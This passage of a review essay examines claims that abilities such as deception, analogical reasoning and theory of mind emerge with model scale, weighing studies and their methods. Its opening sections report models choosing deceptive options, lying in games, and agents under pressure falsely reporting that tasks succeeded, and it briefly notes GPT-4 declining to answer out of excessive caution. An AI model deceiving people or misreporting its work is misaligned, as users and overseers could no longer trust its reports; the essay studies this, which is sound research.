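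Another of Hagendorff's experiments makes this rule unlikely, at least for GPT-4. He replaced the burglar with an ordinary visitor who asked where the expensive object was, and removed the wish to stop a burglar. GPT-4 pointed to the wrong room in 1 of 240 of these stories, compared with 236 of 240 with the burglar, so its answer depended on the goal in the story. The contrast was weaker on the label task, with 23% deceptive choices for the visitor and 100% for the burglar. Hagendorff ran this comparison only on ChatGPT and GPT-4, so it can't show whether the older models also adjusted to the goal, but less.

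### The same stories in smaller models

*AI Deception* (2023), an early survey, took Hagendorff's results as a hint that the ability to deceive may increase with model scale. *BeHonest* (Chern, Hu and colleagues, 2024) provides a partial test, because it ran adapted versions of the burglar stories on models of several sizes from the same families. It used 50 prompts per task and added a story in which a burglar wants help misleading the police.

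| Model | False recommendation | False label | Misleading the police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 94% | 42% | 98% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 94% | 30% | 100% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 48% | 72% | 86% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 100% | 100% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Deception does not increase consistently with model size. In the Llama 2 family, the largest model did worst on false recommendations and best on false labels. The smallest Llama 3 model scored 100%, as did a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters on false recommendations. Davinci-003 had earlier scored only 63% across Hagendorff's two first-order tasks, despite having an estimated 175 billion parameters.

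The comparison with Hagendorff's figures is loose because the prompts differed. Chern and colleagues also do not report presenting both option orders, so position bias could have raised or lowered some of these scores. They did look at the answers behind the low scores of the smaller Llama 2 models. In some answers that counted as non-deceptive, the model wrote that it was creating "a red herring that will mislead the burglar" but picked the wrong option. These answers scored zero, the same as answers that showed no aim to deceive.

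A second comparison within one model family found a modest rise in deception with size. *Caught in the Act* (2025), a study of how to detect deception from a model's internal activity, tested Qwen models instructed to deceive. It counted 66.5% of responses as deceptive for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 79.2% for one with 14 billion. Two sizes are too few to show how the rate changes with size, but it rose only 13 points over a ninefold increase, so any jump between them was probably small.

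### Being able to deceive and tending to

GPT-4o misled burglars every time but never misled the police, so it was able to tell such a lie but declined to deceive for a bad purpose. The burglar stories measure whether a model can choose a deceptive option when the story supplies the goal. They don't measure how often a model deceives when nobody has given it a reason to, and that rate can rise while the ability falls, or the reverse. Hagendorff writes that his study cannot show how inclined models are to deceive in general.

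Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, accepts that Hagendorff found an important difference between generations of models, but disputes that it is evidence of a deceptive aim arising inside them. He sums up the objection as "Emergent capability is not evidence of emergent provenance", where provenance means the source of the goal or strategy. In the burglar stories, the goal comes from the prompt.

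The two-option format arguably supplies the strategy too, since the deceptive move is one of the choices. An experiment by Shkolnikov suggests that this makes deception easier to elicit than if the model had to come up with the lie itself. He gave two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, a story about a trading system that had used inside information. In one condition, the prompt gave the system a motive for hiding this from its manager. In another, it also described the tactic of crediting the trade to public analysis. Adding the tactic raised the models' preference for concealment by about 48 percentage points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen.

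Shkolnikov also found that both models leaned further towards concealment when the manager did not already know about the tip, by 33 points in Gemma and 13 in Qwen. The effect nearly vanished when he phrased the question negatively. The result is still some evidence that what the other person knows can influence a model's choice, which the burglar stories alone can't establish. He measured how strongly the models leaned towards concealment before they gave an answer, so these figures do not depend on a threshold.

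In *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) removed the instruction to deceive. Eight models played a game in which each chose A or B, sent the other player a free-form message, and won if that player guessed wrong. A run counted as deceptive if the message contradicted the model's choice. Each model played 144 times at temperature 1, with the options in varying orders.

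The eight models deceived in 0, 2, 7, 23, 32, 41, 41 and 71 of the 144 runs, with no clear break between models that deceive and models that don't. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, never deceived in these runs, although ChatGPT had misled the burglars in Hagendorff's scenarios at least 90% of the time. When the other player chose first, so that a lie could no longer help, GPT-4 Turbo's count fell from 23 to 0 and Llama 3 70B's from 71 to 25.

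Taylor and Bergen conclude that models with better reasoning tend to deceive more, but the trend is loose. Seven of the models have a published score on a mathematics test, and the correlation between that score and the number of deceptive runs is about 0.54 (calculated here from their counts). Seven models are too few to rule out chance.

Wu and colleagues found the opposite trend. They gave 16 models logic problems about who could pass a message to whom, with no mention of deception. They looked for models that failed a long question but then got an easier part of it right, and for models that did better when the correct answer was "yes" than when it was "no". They treat high scores on both measures together as evidence of deception. Larger models tended to score lower, though not always. Wu and colleagues grant that the first measure alone can't distinguish deception from a lack of ability,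 and Shkolnikov argues that ordinary reasoning errors could produce both patterns. If he is right, larger models may score lower only because they are better at logic.

According to *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), it is settled that models can deceive strategically, and the open questions are when they will and how this changes with scale. The most recent evidence is *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine models released by late 2026 as agents on professional tasks. Its 1,532 tasks came in two versions, a neutral one and one that added pressure, a reward, weak checking or conflicting demands. In a typical deception, a model claimed that a download had succeeded after the system had reported that the file did not exist.

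The extra sentences affected how often models deceived far more than most differences between models did. On long tasks, Grok 4.5 deceived in 3% of neutral cases and almost 100% of the others. More capable models generally deceived less when reporting the results of using tools, but showed a weak tendency to deceive more in programming. On long tasks, many rates were too close to 100% to show a trend. Xu and colleagues conclude that capability alone cannot explain the rates.

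A further test on Claude Opus 5 combined the inducements. As their number rose from one to four, deception fell from 58.7% to 19.3% and refusals rose from 24.2% to 57.0%, though the model was no less able to deceive. Deception rates across model versions also depend on both ability and willingness, so a sudden rise or fall could come from a change in how readily the models refuse.

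## In what sense is analogical reasoning in GPT-3 emergent?

Kosinski and Hagendorff each compared ten or more models. Webb and colleagues drew their main results from one, text-davinci-003, so there is no curve of performance against model size that a different metric could smooth out. They claim that GPT-3 has an ability it was not trained for, and the dispute that followed was about whether it really had such an ability.

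### Four kinds of analogy

For the first test, Webb and colleagues invented the Digit Matrices, a text version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, which psychologists use to measure how well people reason about new problems. Each problem is a grid of digits with the last cell missing. This one combines two rules:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 7 1 | 8 9 | 6 3 |
| Middle | 6 9 | 7 3 | 5 1 |
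| Bottom | 5 3 | 6 1 | ? |

The first digit falls by 1 at each step down a column, so the missing cell must begin with 4. The second digits in each row are 1, 3 and 9 in some order, and the bottom row lacks a 9, so the answer is 4 9.

In the letter-string problems, "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", and the solver must change "i j k l" in the same way. Most people answer "i j k m". Harder versions reverse the second string, double its letters or replace them with words, as when "cold cool warm" should become "cold cool hot". The verbal analogies take the form "love is to hate as rich is to…", with "poor" and "wealthy" as the options.

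The last test uses stories, such as one in which a hunter shoots at a hawk and misses. The hawk gives him feathers for his arrows, and he promises never to shoot at hawks again. The solver then compares it with two stories about a country that makes computers. In one, the country survives an attack, sells computers to its attacker and wins a promise of peace. In the other, it sells the computers first and is attacked anyway. The two stories have similar events, but only the first shares the hawk story's chain of causes.

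### GPT-3 against the students

| Test | Students | Odds ratio (above 1 favours GPT-3) |
|---|---|---|
| Digit Matrices, writing the answer | 40 | 1.88 |
| Digit Matrices, choosing from eight answers | the same 40 | 6.27 |
| Letter strings | 57 | 1.76 |
| Stories | 54 | 0.37 |

The odds of a right answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and an odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's. If students solved 60% of a set of problems, their odds would be 1.5. A ratio of 1.88 would then put GPT-3 at about 74%, and 6.27 would put it at 90%. GPT-3's lead on the matrices therefore depends heavily on whether it writes the answer or picks it from a list.

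GPT-3 did as well as people or better on most of the verbal analogy problem sets. People were clearly better at the stories. Fifteen of the 54 students chose the right story every time, while GPT-3 did not reliably beat chance when the two stories had different characters and settings, as the hawk and computer stories do.

How GPT-3 compares with people also depends on who takes the test. In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell gave the simplest letter-string problems to paid online participants, who scored higher than the students had and generally beat the GPT models.

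### Four variants of one base model

In their supplement, Webb and colleagues compare four variants of GPT-3. OpenAI trained the first, davinci, only to predict text from the web. OpenAI then trained code-davinci-002 further on public computer code, trained that model on example prompts and replies to make text-davinci-002, and used human feedback to produce text-davinci-003. The later variants had more training data and computation, but all four derive from the same base model with 175 billion parameters, so the number of parameters can't explain the differences between them.

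Text-davinci-003 did best overall. Code-davinci-002 did well on the matrices and letter strings but scored near chance on the verbal analogies, on which plain davinci did relatively well. Webb and colleagues think the training on code helped because matrices and letter strings have a regular structure similar to code. If so, GPT-3's skill at matrices is untrained only in a limited sense, since OpenAI had trained it on similarly structured material for another purpose. They also think that training on prompts made the later variants better at working out what a problem required, which would raise scores without adding any skill at analogy.

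GPT-4 was new, and Webb and colleagues could test it only on the stories, which they entered by hand on the ChatGPT website. They attribute its better scores at least partly to a larger model and more training data. But they acknowledge that very little is known about GPT-4, so their expectation that further scaling will help is only a forecast.

In a follow-up paper, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell found a position bias in these GPT-4 results. GPT-4 had chosen correctly on 16 of 18 problems when the right story came first, but on only 11 when it came second. When they repeated the test, GPT-4 got all 18 right with the correct story first and 13 with it second, so it solved 13 problems in both orders. People scored 78% in either order.

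### What an exact answer measures

Scoring can still distort the results for a single model. When GPT-3 wrote its own answer to a matrix with rules like those above, Webb and colleagues gave credit only for the right digits in the right order. A one-rule problem has a one-digit answer, and a three-rule problem has a three-digit answer. If each digit has an independent 90% chance of being right, accuracy is 90% on one-rule problems and 0.9³ ≈ 73% on three-rule problems. Scores would therefore fall as rules were added, even if each rule remained equally easy to find.

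Webb and colleagues treat this decline as a sign of human-like reasoning, because people also do worse as the number of rules grows. But they scored the students by the same standard, so answer length could have contributed to both declines. Better evidence comes from comparing three-rule problems with answers of equal length, since length can't explain differences between them. GPT-3 did worse on these when the rules were of different kinds than when one kind was repeated, and so did the students, though to a lesser degree.

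The formula p^L works poorly for letter strings, in which most of the answer is copied from the question. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports separate results for each letter on three-letter versions of these problems. In one type, the first letter moves back one place in the alphabet, so "b c d" becomes "a c d". After two worked examples, a Gemma model got the changed letter right 23.6% of the time and the unchanged last letter right 100% of the time. Partial credit would be misleading because a model that repeated the original string would get two of the three letters right. A better continuous metric would be the probability the model gives to the correct changed letter.

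Letter-string problems also have no single correct answer. Someone who turns "i j k l" into "i j k e" may have inferred the rule "replace the last letter with e", which fits the example. Lewis and Mitchell examined samples of wrong answers and found that 39% of people's errors followed a valid alternative rule, compared with 22% of GPT-4's and 6% of GPT-3's. An answer marked wrong was therefore more likely to reflect sensible reasoning if it came from a person than if it came from GPT-3.

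### The shuffled alphabet

Whether GPT-3 solved these problems "without any direct training" depends on what was in its training text. Webb and colleagues wrote the matrices and letter strings themselves, but they note that several web pages discuss letter-string problems. They asked GPT-3 to describe such problems and found no sign that it had learned about them. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, call this weak evidence and argue that a claim of zero-shot reasoning requires ruling out memorisation. ChatGPT gave examples of such problems when they asked for one, though they note that it was trained on more data than GPT-3.

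Hodel and West also changed the problems so that memorised examples would be little help. This approach comes from *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), which tested models on altered versions of familiar tasks, such as arithmetic in base 9. Hodel and West used a shuffled alphabet that begins x y l k w b f z t n j r q a, and moved letters two places instead of one. If "x y l k" becomes "x y l b", then "t n j r" should become "t n j a".

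GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six types of problem, while 121 students did about as well as they did on the ordinary problems. GPT-3 handled the other two types, removing a repeated letter and sorting. Hodel and West suggest that these were easier because the model only had to delete or rearrange letters already in the question.

Lewis and Mitchell varied the alphabet more systematically, moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters or replacing the letters with symbols. People's accuracy stayed roughly constant, but the models' accuracy fell as the alphabet became less familiar, and fell sharply again with symbols. Across all the alphabets, including the normal one, people averaged 75%, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can* (2026) similarly reports that children and adults carried the skill over to unfamiliar domains, but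 the language models did not.

### Was counting the obstacle?

Webb and his co-authors replied that the shuffled alphabet also tests whether a model can work out positions in an unfamiliar list, which it must do to see that a letter has moved two places. Language models are known to count badly. In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2025), they gave problems with Hodel and West's alphabet to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Ordinary GPT-4 solved 21.7% of the problems, while the version with code performed at roughly the human level. When told not to use code, that version solved 22.5%, so the improvement came from the code.

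GPT-4 used code without being told to, mostly to look up each letter's position. In one problem it converted "q a h v" and "q a h m" to 12, 13, 14, 15 and 12, 13, 14, 17, identified that the last number had risen by two, and applied the same step to a new string. Asking it to reason step by step without code helped less. When Webb and colleagues asked it directly how far apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet, it was right only 10.8% of the time, although the letters were never more than two places apart.

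In the 2024 preprint by Webb and colleagues, GPT-4 with code performed at roughly the human level but still got 50 of 120 problems wrong, an accuracy of 58%. Almost half of the errors followed a valid alternative rule. On one type of problem, which required extending a sequence by a letter two places on, it failed nine times out of ten. It treated the step as one place in all nine failures, without using code to measure it, and got the tenth problem right when it did use code. This pattern fits the counting explanation well.

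Lewis and Mitchell reject the claim that these problems require counting, because a solver needs to know only which letter comes next. GPT-4 could name the next letter almost perfectly for their shuffled alphabets but still failed many of the analogies. They add that turning letters into numbers converts an unfamiliar problem into a familiar number sequence, and that code helped less on problem types where numbers are less useful, such as sorting. Webb and colleagues accept that the code makes the problem more familiar, but argue that people also solve new problems by recasting them.

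Lewis and Mitchell gave GPT-4 a letter and asked for its neighbour, while Webb and colleagues gave it two letters and asked for the distance between them. An analogy requires something like both skills, since the solver has to find the relation in the first pair before applying it to the second. If GPT-4 can't detect the relation, it is debatable whether it has a separate problem with counting or is failing at the first step of the analogy. The counting explanation is more convincing for letters that move two places than for letters that move one.

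Counting also can't explain some of the other failures. Lewis and Mitchell changed the Digit Matrices so that the missing cell could be anywhere in the grid:

| | Original matrices | Missing cell moved | Digits replaced by symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 77% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81% | 48% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 81% | 48% | 79% |

GPT-4 could locate the gap in all nine positions of a simple grid, so it probably understood the format. In the original test, the missing cell always came last, so the model only had to continue the text, as it was trained to do. The extra difficulty may come from having to fill a gap in the middle. But it is hard to explain by memorisation alone why the model scored 48%, far above chance when it must write its own answer, and why replacing the digits with symbols made little difference.

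Webb and colleagues had used a similar defence for an earlier failure. They gave GPT-3 a story about a genie, then a children's problem with the same difficulty, which was to move gumballs to a bowl out of reach. GPT-3 matched the parts of the story to the parts of the problem but proposed solutions that made no mechanical sense. Webb and colleagues attributed this to its physical reasoning rather than its grasp of analogy. That distinction is reasonable, and psychologists make it with children too. But by the same reasoning, successes can also come from something other than analogy, including familiarity with number patterns or a conveniently placed gap.

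The evidence supports an ability GPT-3 was not specifically trained for, but a narrower one than the "very general capacity" Webb and colleagues ascribe to it. The matrices are the strongest evidence, since their format was new and no developer is known to have targeted it. The results with code support the original claim less strongly, because they concern GPT-4 with a tool, while the claim was about GPT-3 without one.

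### Could the ability have appeared suddenly?

None of these experiments measures the ability across a matched model series. Newer versions didn't always score higher, since GPT-3 outscored both of its successors on the letter strings with altered alphabets. Lewis and Mitchell suggest that additional training beyond completing text may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did slightly worse than GPT-3 on the original letter strings. Running code also raised GPT-4's score sharply without changing its size, as step-by-step reasoning had done in the burglar stories.

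The survey *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) describes a related study by Musker and colleagues in which smaller models did much worse than people, which fits either a sudden or a gradual improvement. Model size is also not a simple guide to performance. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* reports that a Qwen model with about 4 billion parameters, given two worked examples, solved most three-letter problems in which the last letter moves forward. GPT-3 is more than forty times as large, although it had to solve longer strings without examples.

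Newer models can also do well on a standard analogy test but fail a harder version. Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025) report in *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?* that the score of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 fell from 80.6% to 23.2% when they made Raven-style problems harder and less certain.

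## What can ten or eleven models show about the effect of scale?

To learn whether size produces an ability, researchers would train several models on the same text by the same methods and change only the number of parameters. The psychological studies instead compared models that companies had already released. A later model may have more parameters, but it usually also has more training text and more training on instructions and human feedback. Its training text also runs to a later date, so the text may include more discussion of the tests. Any of these changes could raise a score, and ten or eleven models are too few to separate their effects.

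### Five models of almost the same size

Kosinski wanted to see how performance changes "as LLMs grow larger and more sophisticated", which are already two different things. His eleven models were:

| Model | Parameters | Date | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 117 million | June 2018 | 0% |
| GPT-3 ada-001 | 350 million | May 2020 | 0% |
| GPT-3 babbage-001 | 1.3 billion | May 2020 | 0% |
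| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | February 2019 | 0% |
| GPT-3 curie-001 | 6.7 billion | May 2020 | 0% |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | July 2022 | 0% |
| GPT-3 davinci-001 | 175 billion | May 2020 | 0% |
| GPT-3 davinci-002 | 175 billion | January 2022 | 5% |
| GPT-3 davinci-003 | 175 billion | November 2022 | 20% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 175 billion | March 2023 | 20% |
| GPT-4 | unknown | June 2023 | 75% |

The GPT-3 sizes are an outsider's estimates, and OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size. In his discussion, Kosinski still calls GPT-4 the "latest and largest" of the models.

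Five of the eleven models have 175 or 176 billion parameters, yet their scores range from 0% to 20%, so the number of parameters can't explain the differences among them. Release date predicts the scores much better. When the models are ordered by date, the scores never fall except at BLOOM, which came from a different developer. Release date is a proxy for whatever developers changed between releases, including the extra stages of training that the later davinci models received. Those stages also added text and computation, so scale did grow in those two senses.

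Outside researchers disagree about which model received which training. Webb and his co-authors say that training with human feedback began with davinci-003, while Kosinski and his co-authors, in a paper discussed below, say it began with davinci-002.

The four GPT-3 models from May 2020, which range from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, are the closest thing in this list to an experiment on size. All four score zero in the journal version, but in the March 2023 preprint davinci-001 solved about 40% of the tasks and the three smaller models almost none. The fairest comparison in the study therefore shows a large effect of size in the preprint and none in the journal version. The list also has no small model with the later kinds of training, so we can't tell whether the training that improved the davinci models would have helped a model with 1.3 billion parameters.

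### Applying the emergence score

The emergence score that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search BIG-Bench comes from Srivastava and colleagues, and anyone can calculate it for Kosinski's models too. With the models in order of size,

emergence score = ± (highest result − lowest result) / √(median of the squared steps),

where a step is the difference between one model's result and the next. The sign is positive if the highest result belongs to a larger model than the lowest. The statistic compares the total rise with a typical step. If eleven models climb from 0% to 100% in equal steps of 10 points, the score is 100/10 = 10. If ten models alternate between 1% and 2% and the eleventh reaches 90%, the typical step is 1 point and the score is 89.

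The steps between Kosinski's models, in the order of the table above, are 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 5, 15, 0 and 55 points. Seven of the ten are zero, so the median is zero, and the score is undefined because the formula divides 75 by zero.

The typical step is zero only because most of the models are at the bottom of the scale, where the test can't distinguish between them, so a rise infinitely larger than that step doesn't necessarily show an extreme case of emergence. If three of the weakest models, babbage excluded, had each solved one task by luck, so that the first seven results alternated between 0% and 2.5%, the typical step would be 2.5 points and the score would be 30.

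The order of the models is also a problem. The formula requires each model to be larger than the one before, so BLOOM should come after the 175-billion-parameter models, and GPT-4's place is a guess. The four models with 175 billion parameters can't be ordered by size. The score remains undefined if they stay in order of date, but it is about 7 if davinci-003 and davinci-002 swap places, even though the models themselves are unchanged.

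The standard used in the BIG-Bench search was a score of about 100, which a test with 40 tasks could never have reached. With eleven models and steps that are multiples of 2.5 points, the highest finite score the formula can give is about 57.

Fitting a curve to so few models would not be much more reliable. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) examines formulas that predict a model's performance from its size and training, and finds that a single atypical model can cause large errors. Each of Kosinski's models also comes from a single training run, and Zhao and colleagues found that training runs for models of the same size can differ sharply by chance.

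### Errors that emerged and then disappeared

One study in this literature reports a trend that reversed. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, gave ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to GPT-4, puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In one, a growing colony of bats fills a cave in 60 days, doubling every day, and the question is when the cave was half full. The tempting answer is 30 days, but the right one is 59. The models and 455 people answered puzzles from a set of 150:

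| | Tempting wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 babbage | under 5% | 15% |
| GPT-3 curie | 21% | 15% |
| GPT-3 davinci-003 | 80% | 5% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 15% | 59% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 0% | 96% |
| People | 55% | 38% |

The smallest models mostly gave evasive or nonsensical answers. Nearly all of babbage's and curie's right answers came on puzzles that a model can solve by repeating a number from the question. The largest GPT-3 models could interpret the puzzles well enough to produce the tempting wrong answer, and did so 70% to 90% of the time. The trend up to that point suggested that larger models would make more of these human-like errors. ChatGPT-3.5 made far fewer, although it is probably no larger than davinci-003, since OpenAI made it by training that model further for chat. The researchers conclude that size alone is unlikely to explain the change.

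Accuracy in this series falls from 15% to 5% and then climbs steeply between two models of similar size, so the climb can't be an effect of parameter count. Wei regards a fall followed by a steep rise as the hardest pattern to explain by a change of metric, and he may be right about that.

The actual cause is less clear. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote out its reasoning in 97% of its answers, which the older models did not do. But when the researchers told it to give only the shortest possible answer, its accuracy hardly changed. They suggest two other causes: a more elaborate form of human feedback, in which trainers played both the user and the assistant, and exposure to similar puzzles in training.

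A little exposure would have been enough, since showing davinci-003 two solved puzzles of one type raised its accuracy on that type from 2% to 92%. On the type with the bats, seven solved examples raised it from 12% to 92%. The puzzles of each type were so alike that one improvement in a model could correct its answers to nearly all of them at once, which makes the change look more abrupt, as with the burglar stories. Exposure is a weaker explanation for the gains on the study's other test, 50 varied questions that each contained a false assumption, such as how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. The share of right answers on that test still rose from 18% for davinci-003 to 74% for ChatGPT-3.5.

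### Giving every model the same practice

If models differ in how well their training prepared them for a test, one remedy is to prepare them all equally. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, tried this on 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They distinguish training on the test's actual questions, which is cheating, from training on the same kind of task, which they consider acceptable or at least unavoidable. Developers train on the same kind of task when they add question-and-answer text to the training data, or choose the data mixture that does best on benchmarks.

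They first compared models from before and after November 2023, when developers began to report such practices. With the same amount of training computation, the newer models scored 7 percentage points higher on the MMLU exam questions and 19 points higher on the GSM8K word problems. They then trained every model further on the same material, either about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks or about 600,000 mathematics problems. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on both tests because the older models gained much more from this training. Some of the older models rose from chance level to well above it.

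The researchers also created the gap themselves by giving older models practice and comparing them with the same models before practice. The practised versions scored about 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K. When the researchers then gave both versions further practice, these leads disappeared.

The same treatment moved the point at which ability appeared to emerge. Before practice, the older models scored near chance on MMLU until they reached a certain amount of training computation, and then improved. With more practice questions, scores left chance level in ever smaller models:

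| Practice questions | Training computation at which scores leave chance | Variation explained by a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² operations | 63% |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 80% |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 91% |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 95% |

The threshold fell by a factor of 23, from about that of a model with 6.9 billion parameters to that of one with 410 million. By the last row, a straight line fits accuracy against the logarithm of computation almost perfectly. The metric was accuracy throughout. When the models had no practice, switching to the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues recommend, did not remove the jump on MMLU. A jump can therefore remain after a change of metric and still depend on how familiar the models are with the test's format.

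The practice may have taught the models the ability itself. This is hard to rule out for the mathematics problems, because 600,000 worked problems could well teach some mathematics. For MMLU, there is good evidence against it. The researchers also ran that test without listing the options, by checking which answer the model rated the most likely continuation of the question. On this version, the newer models had almost no lead over the older ones, even without practice. The newer models seem to have been better at multiple-choice questions without having more knowledge. Zhao and colleagues likewise suspect that learning the answer format drives the jumps on MMLU.

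If psychologists used this method to train models on false-belief stories, old and new models would be on an equal footing, but success would no longer count as evidence of an untrained ability. They may be able to avoid this problem, because the practice material doesn't have to resemble the test closely. Practice on one set of multiple-choice questions also removed the newer models' lead on multiple-choice versions of two other benchmarks. Psychologists could first train every model to complete short stories unrelated to beliefs, then give it the false-belief tasks.

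### One size, with and without instruction tuning

*LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026) compared only five models, but two of them, PaLM and Flan-PaLM, have the same size and initial training. Google made Flan-PaLM by training PaLM to follow instructions. The models read seven short stories and judged statements about them true or false. Some statements concerned plain facts in the story, and others concerned nested states of mind, such as what one character thinks another believes about a third.

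| Model | Parameters | Further training | Mental-state statements | Factual statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 35 billion | none | 50% | 50% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | none | 59% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 175 billion | instructions | 52% | 63% |
| Flan-PaLM | 540 billion | instructions | 84% | 94% |
| GPT-4 | unpublished | instructions, human feedback | 89% | 94% |
| People | | | 90% | 98% |

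Instruction tuning added 25 points to PaLM's score on mental states without changing the model's size. Street and colleagues nevertheless report a positive relationship between size and theory of mind, relying on an unofficial estimate of 1.7 trillion parameters for GPT-4. To reconcile this relationship with PaLM's poor result, they suggest that the potential for theory of mind arises between 175 billion and 540 billion parameters and that tuning is needed to bring it out. This suggestion rests on a comparison between GPT-3.5 and Flan-PaLM, which come from different companies and differ in many other ways. They say testing it would require more models with published sizes and training methods. A smaller PaLM with the same tuning would be a better test.

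A simpler explanation is that LaMDA, PaLM and GPT-3.5 struggled to answer true-or-false questions of any kind, so their low scores are weak evidence about theory of mind in particular. PaLM and GPT-3.5 scored 60% and 63% on the factual statements, not far above the 50% that a model would get by guessing, although Street and colleagues write in their discussion that both did well. Tuning raised PaLM's score on the factual statements by 34 points, more than it raised the score on mental states. LaMDA answered "true" every time. PaLM answered "true" to 73% of all statements when the question offered that word first, and to 47% when it came second.

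The scoring may also hide progress. The researchers had each model's probabilities for "true" and "false", but they counted an answer as "true" whenever the share for "true" was above 50%. They have published the data, so others could look for gradual differences among the three weaker models.

### What the referees asked for

In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave models and people a wider range of tests, covering false beliefs, irony, hints, misunderstandings and faux pas. Their first manuscript included only GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* shows how they came to add other models.

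In October 2023, the editors told the team to repeat the analysis on an open model, and mentioned the chat version of Llama 2. The first referee had raised this concern, pointing out that nobody could replicate the results exactly because OpenAI's models are closed and keep changing. The second referee wanted a wider comparison that could separate the effects of training, size and human feedback, and thought the manuscript better suited to a conference. The third complained that the abstract was too lukewarm, saying the experiments "conclusively demonstrate theory of mind capabilities at human level for GPT-4".

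The team added three Llama 2 chat models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, which gave the study three sizes from one family. The article reports results only for the largest, and results for the other two are in the supplement. In the next round of review, the second referee still opposed the paper, arguing that well-known tests are the lowest bar for a model that may have memorised them, and that the paper was a snapshot of a fast-moving field. The journal published the paper in May 2024.

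The ranking of the models changes from test to test. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the largest Llama 2 all answered the false-belief stories almost perfectly, but these were the classic stories and close copies of them, without the true-belief controls that Kosinski added. A test that every model passes, or that every model fails, can't show an effect of size. On irony, hints and misunderstandings, GPT-4 matched or beat people, while Llama 2 did worse than people. On faux pas, Llama 2 did better than people, GPT-4 did worse, and GPT-3.5 got almost everything wrong.

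On the faux pas test alone, Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, would rank above GPT-4. The key question is whether the speaker knew the fact that made the remark hurtful, and the right answer is always no. Strachan and colleagues therefore wrote new versions in which the speaker did know, or might have. Llama 2 did not distinguish between these two, so its high score probably came from a habit of assuming ignorance. GPT-4 did distinguish between them. In the original test it had mostly replied that the story didn't give enough information, but when asked which answer was more likely, it was right every time. The researchers attribute its earlier answers to excessive caution, possibly a result of the measures developers use to restrain their models. If so, its low score was due to how OpenAI had trained it to answer and had little to do with scale.

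### Larger samples of released models

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) criticises the reliance on a few closed models. Most companies do not disclose a closed model's size, how much text it was trained on or what kind of tuning it had, and they may withdraw the model. The only model in an earlier study by some of the same researchers, davinci-002, has been withdrawn.

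They repeated that study with 41 open models from five families and used a regression to estimate the separate effects of parameters, training text and instruction tuning on accuracy in a false-belief task. Only the number of parameters had a significant effect, of about 8 percentage points for every tenfold increase. Together, the three factors explained 44% of the variation between models. The best model had 13 billion parameters, less than half as many as the largest.

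Trott and colleagues found no effect of tuning, which seems to contradict the 25 points that tuning added to PaLM. The likely reason for the difference is that their models had to complete a sentence, which a base model does naturally, while PaLM had to answer a question. The regression can't show whether performance rose suddenly with scale, because it would fit a straight line even to a jump.

With even more models, researchers can allow for other shapes. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used about 100 public models and assumed that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn training computation into general capability. On that assumption, several abilities that others had called emergent follow a smooth S-shaped curve, which the paper predicted from small models. The method can also forecast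 GPT-4's performance as an agent from its results on simpler benchmarks. But that forecast relates one set of test scores to another, so it doesn't show how much of GPT-4's performance came from its size.

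## What do more sensitive tests find in smaller models?

Even comparing models that differ only in size can mislead if the smaller ones have trouble with the test itself. Developmental psychologists face the same problem with children. A young child who fails a test may lack the ability, or may have had trouble remembering the facts, holding back a tempting answer or understanding the question. Psychologists call these extra difficulties task demands. For example, infants of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, well before they can say the word, so a researcher who counts spoken words will date their first vocabulary later than one who tracks their eyes. For similar reasons, psychologists disagree about when children begin to understand that other people can hold false beliefs. Some find signs of this understanding in children under two when the test doesn't rely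 on complex language.

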